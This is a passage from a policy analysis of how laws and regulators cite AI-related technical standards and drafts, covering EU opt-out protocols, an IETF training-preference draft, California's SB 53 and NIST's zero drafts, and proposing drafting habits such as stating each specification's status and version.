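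The CCIA post also argues that the Commission is not a standards body and should not impose technical standards on its own. It objects in particular to TDMRep, which French publishers developed through a W3C Community Group, and to the Creator Assertions Working Group's format, which is closely related to C2PA's. This objection is partly right. The Code expressly allows protocols that no standards body has approved, so the Commission could list one that everyone had agreed on without exceeding its role. But the Commission could not honestly describe TDMRep as "generally agreed" while the companies that would have to read it call it unworkable.

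The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), a reply to members of the European Parliament, describes the second group of protocols as those "otherwise identified in a process facilitated at EU level". This summary omits the rule's requirements of wide adoption and general agreement, which protect developers from having to implement one industry's preferred format.

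By October the process had still not produced agreement. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points for another Commission consultation dated 19 October, includes "No agreed standard" among the problems with opt-outs. Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, proposes that the EU develop a standard and a registry. The Commission was already studying a registry that would recognise works by digital fingerprints. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the study found such a registry could help creators opt out effectively, because the technology can identify content after someone renames or reformats it.

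Providers have therefore had a legal duty to respect opt-outs since August 2025, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026, without an agreed list of which signals count beyond robots.txt. Even with a list, a publisher that used an unlisted protocol might still have a valid opt-out, because Measure 1.3 leaves rightsholders free to reserve their rights "in any appropriate manner". The Court of Justice also has a case pending, C-250/25, on how to interpret the exception for text and data mining.

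If the Commission does publish a list, it will affect more companies than the Code's signatories, because the questionnaire presents the list as relevant to the AI Act's copyright duty generally and the AI Office supervises all providers of general-purpose models. Following a listed specification would not give providers a presumption of conformity, which only cited harmonised standards give, but few would want to explain to the regulator why they had ignored the list. TDMRep's supporters have already used the Code to promote their protocol, which W3C has not approved as a standard. Their slides for W3C's annual meeting in November 2025 cited the Code to argue that AI providers could not ignore TDMRep.

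### The companies' announcements

The four companies that backed Kelley's draft at the end of October moved much faster than the Commission. Within a week, they had committed to a mechanism that the AI Preferences group had not yet considered. Cooper reports that all four promised to deploy it by 2027, and that the IETF receives more than 1,000 individual drafts each year.

Their haste has consequences for websites. According to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), Microsoft will stop treating two older signals, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027. Sites that rely on them must switch signals to stay opted out. The first version of Kelley's draft is due to expire about two months later, but the companies can keep honouring its signal whatever happens to the draft.

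Southern (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* that the companies are also handling the signal differently. According to Rijo, Google will also apply it to *grounding* in Gemini, the use of web pages to support an answer when someone asks a question. Kelley's draft is about training, which it defines using the AI Preferences group's vocabulary draft, whose wording participants were still discussing. To learn what the signal does, a publisher therefore has to read Kelley's individual draft, the unfinished working group draft and each company's documentation.

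OpenAI said its announcement strengthened its "continued participation in the IETF standards discussions", but Cooper calls its contributions to the group minimal. Google and Microsoft, which together handle almost all web searches, could have supported a similar signal for search but did not. An accurate announcement would have named the draft, given its status and explained which uses each company would stop.

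### Examples and criteria in place of a named standard

Some regulators mention specifications only as examples. In draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt, ai.txt or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*).

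Robots.txt is an IETF standard, whereas Open Future had found in January that ai.txt no longer seemed to be maintained. Listing them together is still defensible because the guidelines concern personal data, and a site owner who uses an abandoned format to refuse scraping has still refused it. But a developer could wrongly conclude that ai.txt is a current standard that its crawlers must parse, so the guidelines would be clearer if they described both as examples of how owners express a refusal.

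Regulators can also set criteria without naming any specification, as in the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, finished in June 2026. IPTC (2026), which maintains metadata formats for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the criteria. If so, the code in effect refers to C2PA without naming it. Setting criteria lets competitors qualify later and keeps the code from going out of date if C2PA's version number changes. But nobody has to defend the choice in public. A regulator who knows that only one technology fits should name it, explain its status and say that equivalents are acceptable.

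### SB 53 and "industry-consensus best practices"

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers *frontier developers*, companies that train the largest AI models, and puts most of its reporting duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, as Lawfare explains. *SB 53* requires these large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

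The Act defines terms such as "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" but not "industry-consensus best practices" or either kind of standard, so those three terms are open to interpretation.

"International standards" is the easiest. ISO/IEC 42001 qualifies on any definition, while RFC 9309 qualifies under US policy but not under EU law.

The term "national standards" is less clear. Standards bodies use it to mean standards that a national standards body has adopted, which in the United States is ANSI. Many readers would think first of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance that a federal agency wrote after public consultation. A developer can reasonably cite it under SB 53, but should call it a NIST framework.

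"Industry-consensus best practices" is the broadest category. "Industry" suggests that agreement among the leading companies is enough, although "consensus" might suggest a process in which outsiders could object. The obvious documents to cite are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company wrote and published its own policy and can change it. All three policies set thresholds at which a model's dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards, so a developer could cite its competitors' policies as evidence of an industry consensus, and they could cite its policy in return. The companies may well have settled on a good practice, but these citations would show only that they do similar things.

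Published summaries of SB 53 have blurred the phrase further. Lawfare writes of "industry best practices", omitting the word "consensus". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the framework must document a developer's "alignment with national/international standards", which leaves out industry practice and suggests something closer to conformity. The Act requires a developer to describe its approach, but not to conform to any particular standard.

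A developer's description of how it uses a standard can have legal force, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that writes "we comply with ISO/IEC 42001" in its framework has made a promise that an auditor and the state can check, while one that calls its framework "informed by" the standard has promised very little.

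According to the California Legislature's analysis, from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise lawmakers on redefining the Act's scope in light of new technology, research and national and international standards. The department can only recommend changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, criticises this in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It wants federal agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results, and suggests that such standards could grow out of industry commitments. The formal process would let other people challenge practices that companies share.

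### NIST's agent initiative and its zero drafts

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Bucknall and colleagues report that the initiative has supported a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents, and a request for comments on agent security. The concept paper proposes a project to show how organisations can identify agents and control what they may do. The specifications it considers include OAuth, OpenID Connect and the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

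A NIST concept paper considers OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and MCP together, but they have different standing. OAuth 2.0 is an IETF Proposed Standard. OpenID Connect, which lets people sign in to one service with an account from another, comes from the OpenID Foundation, a consortium. MCP is still a proposal. Grouping them is sensible because a demonstration has to use the software that organisations run. But inclusion in the paper means only that NIST thought a specification was worth testing, so a supplier would be wrong to advertise MCP as "NIST-recommended" on this basis.

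NIST's *zero drafts* pilot, announced in 2025, is harder to classify because NIST writes the specification. NIST collects views from interested people, writes a preliminary text, and intends to submit it to a private standards body as a starting point. The texts are called zero drafts because they come before a standards committee's first draft. The first topics included documentation for AI models and datasets, and methods for testing AI systems.

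A zero draft has an official author, unlike the IPv8 proposal, and has gone through public consultation, unlike most company specifications. It is still a proposal because no standards body has agreed to it. The committee that receives it can rewrite or reject it. At ISO and IEC, it would face the same ballots as any other new project, and the United States would have one vote.

NIST writes the first text and leaves approval to others, which is nearly the reverse of the EU's arrangement. This approach fits Circular A-119's preference for consensus standards.

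NIST's approach lets people who can't attend years of committee meetings comment on a zero draft for free, and a committee that starts with a worked-out text may finish sooner. The main risk is that the first complete text shapes everything after it, because participants with less time tend to suggest changes to a draft rather than propose a different one. NIST's initiative on agents also has the stated aim of cementing "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", as Bucknall and colleagues quote it. That gives other countries' delegates good reason to read its texts closely, even if the technical content is sound.

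A zero draft is worth taking seriously as a source of ideas because NIST wrote it, but NIST's authorship doesn't justify requiring compliance with it in a law or contract. The proper citation is "NIST zero draft", with its date and the name of any standards body that has received it.

### How to write a reference

The references above differ most in who has to judge whether a document qualifies.

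| Reference | Who judges | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 9309, in the Code | Nobody needs to | Covers only what RFC 9309 covers |
| Later versions of robots.txt, in the Code | The IETF, by a "demonstration" | The IETF has no step that produces one |
| Widely adopted and generally agreed protocols, in the Code | The Commission and invited stakeholders | They have not agreed |
| SB 53's standards and best practices | Each developer | Undefined terms |
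| Criteria in the EU's marking code | Each signatory | May point to one specification without naming it |

A few habits would avoid most of these difficulties, though each has a cost.

A citation should give a specification's number, version, date and status. "The IETF standard for AI opt-outs" could mean RFC 9309, the AI Preferences drafts or Kelley's proposal, whereas "draft-kelley-aipref-training-preference-signal-00, an individual Internet-Draft of 30 October 2026" identifies a single text. The longer form is clumsy, and most people will skip over it, but the people who have to comply need it. TDMRep should be cited as "a report of a W3C Community Group", not as "a W3C protocol".

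**Approved texts are better suited to setting duties, and drafts to giving examples.** A rule might require developers to respect machine-readable refusals, cite RFC 9309 as mandatory, and mention Kelley's signal as another way for publishers to refuse. Developers would still have to take the example seriously, but the duty would remain if the draft changed or disappeared. The drawback is that a company can't tell from an example exactly which other formats it must read.

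**A citation should say what happens when the text changes.** A fixed reference goes out of date, while "any subsequent version" lets future editors change people's obligations without the regulator's involvement. It is better for a new version to count once the regulator accepts it in a dated notice, with a transition period of some months, though this takes staff time and regulators are often slow. A reference to a draft also needs an end date. If the Commission lists an unstandardised protocol, a review every two years is too infrequent, since a small company can abandon a protocol much sooner. The entry could lapse if nobody is maintaining the protocol or if a standards body approves a replacement.

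Lawmakers could require AI developers to state the status of the specifications they cite and publish. Under SB 53, for example, they could ask a developer to mark each document in its framework as an approved standard, government guidance, a draft or a company's own policy, and to say whether it follows the document or only consulted it. Developers already know the answers, so this would take them little work, and outsiders could check most entries in minutes. A developer that publishes its own specification would also have to state who can change the text and whether any outside body has approved it. Regulators would still have to assess the content, because the labels would not show quality, and a careless ISO standard would get a better label than an excellent company protocol.

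### The objection that risks won't wait

The strongest objection to these habits is that AI changes faster than standards bodies can work. An ISO/IEC project that started this year might not finish until 2029. If laws can impose only agreed standards, companies could face no detailed rules in the meantime, and those that benefit from this could slow the committees down. The opt-out process offers some support for this view, since a year of consultation produced no agreed list, while four companies settled on a mechanism in a week.

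A law can impose a duty without a standard. The AI Act requires providers to respect opt-outs even though there is no agreed protocol for them, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, regardless of what ISO does. Technical documents help people carry out such duties. A regulator that needs more detail quickly can write temporary rules in its own name, but unlike someone who writes an Internet-Draft, it would have to justify them and answer for them in court.

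A legal duty without technical detail is harder to enforce. A publisher who uses TDMRep and a developer who ignores it can both claim to be following the law, and a court may take years to decide between them. This uncertainty hurts small developers and publishers most, since they can't easily pay for legal advice. For an urgent risk, it can be better to require compliance with a draft specification than to require nothing specific.

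Existing drafting habits allow a regulator to require companies to follow a particular version of a draft for a limited time, provided that it calls the text a draft, explains why it can't wait, invites objections and sets a date on which the requirement ends. The Code similarly allowed widely adopted protocols as a temporary measure. But it also required general agreement among groups with opposed interests, which made the measure harder to carry out, and it had no provision for what would happen if those groups failed to agree. A fallback, such as a temporary decision by the Commission after a fixed number of months, would have given both sides a reason to compromise and given publishers an answer by now.
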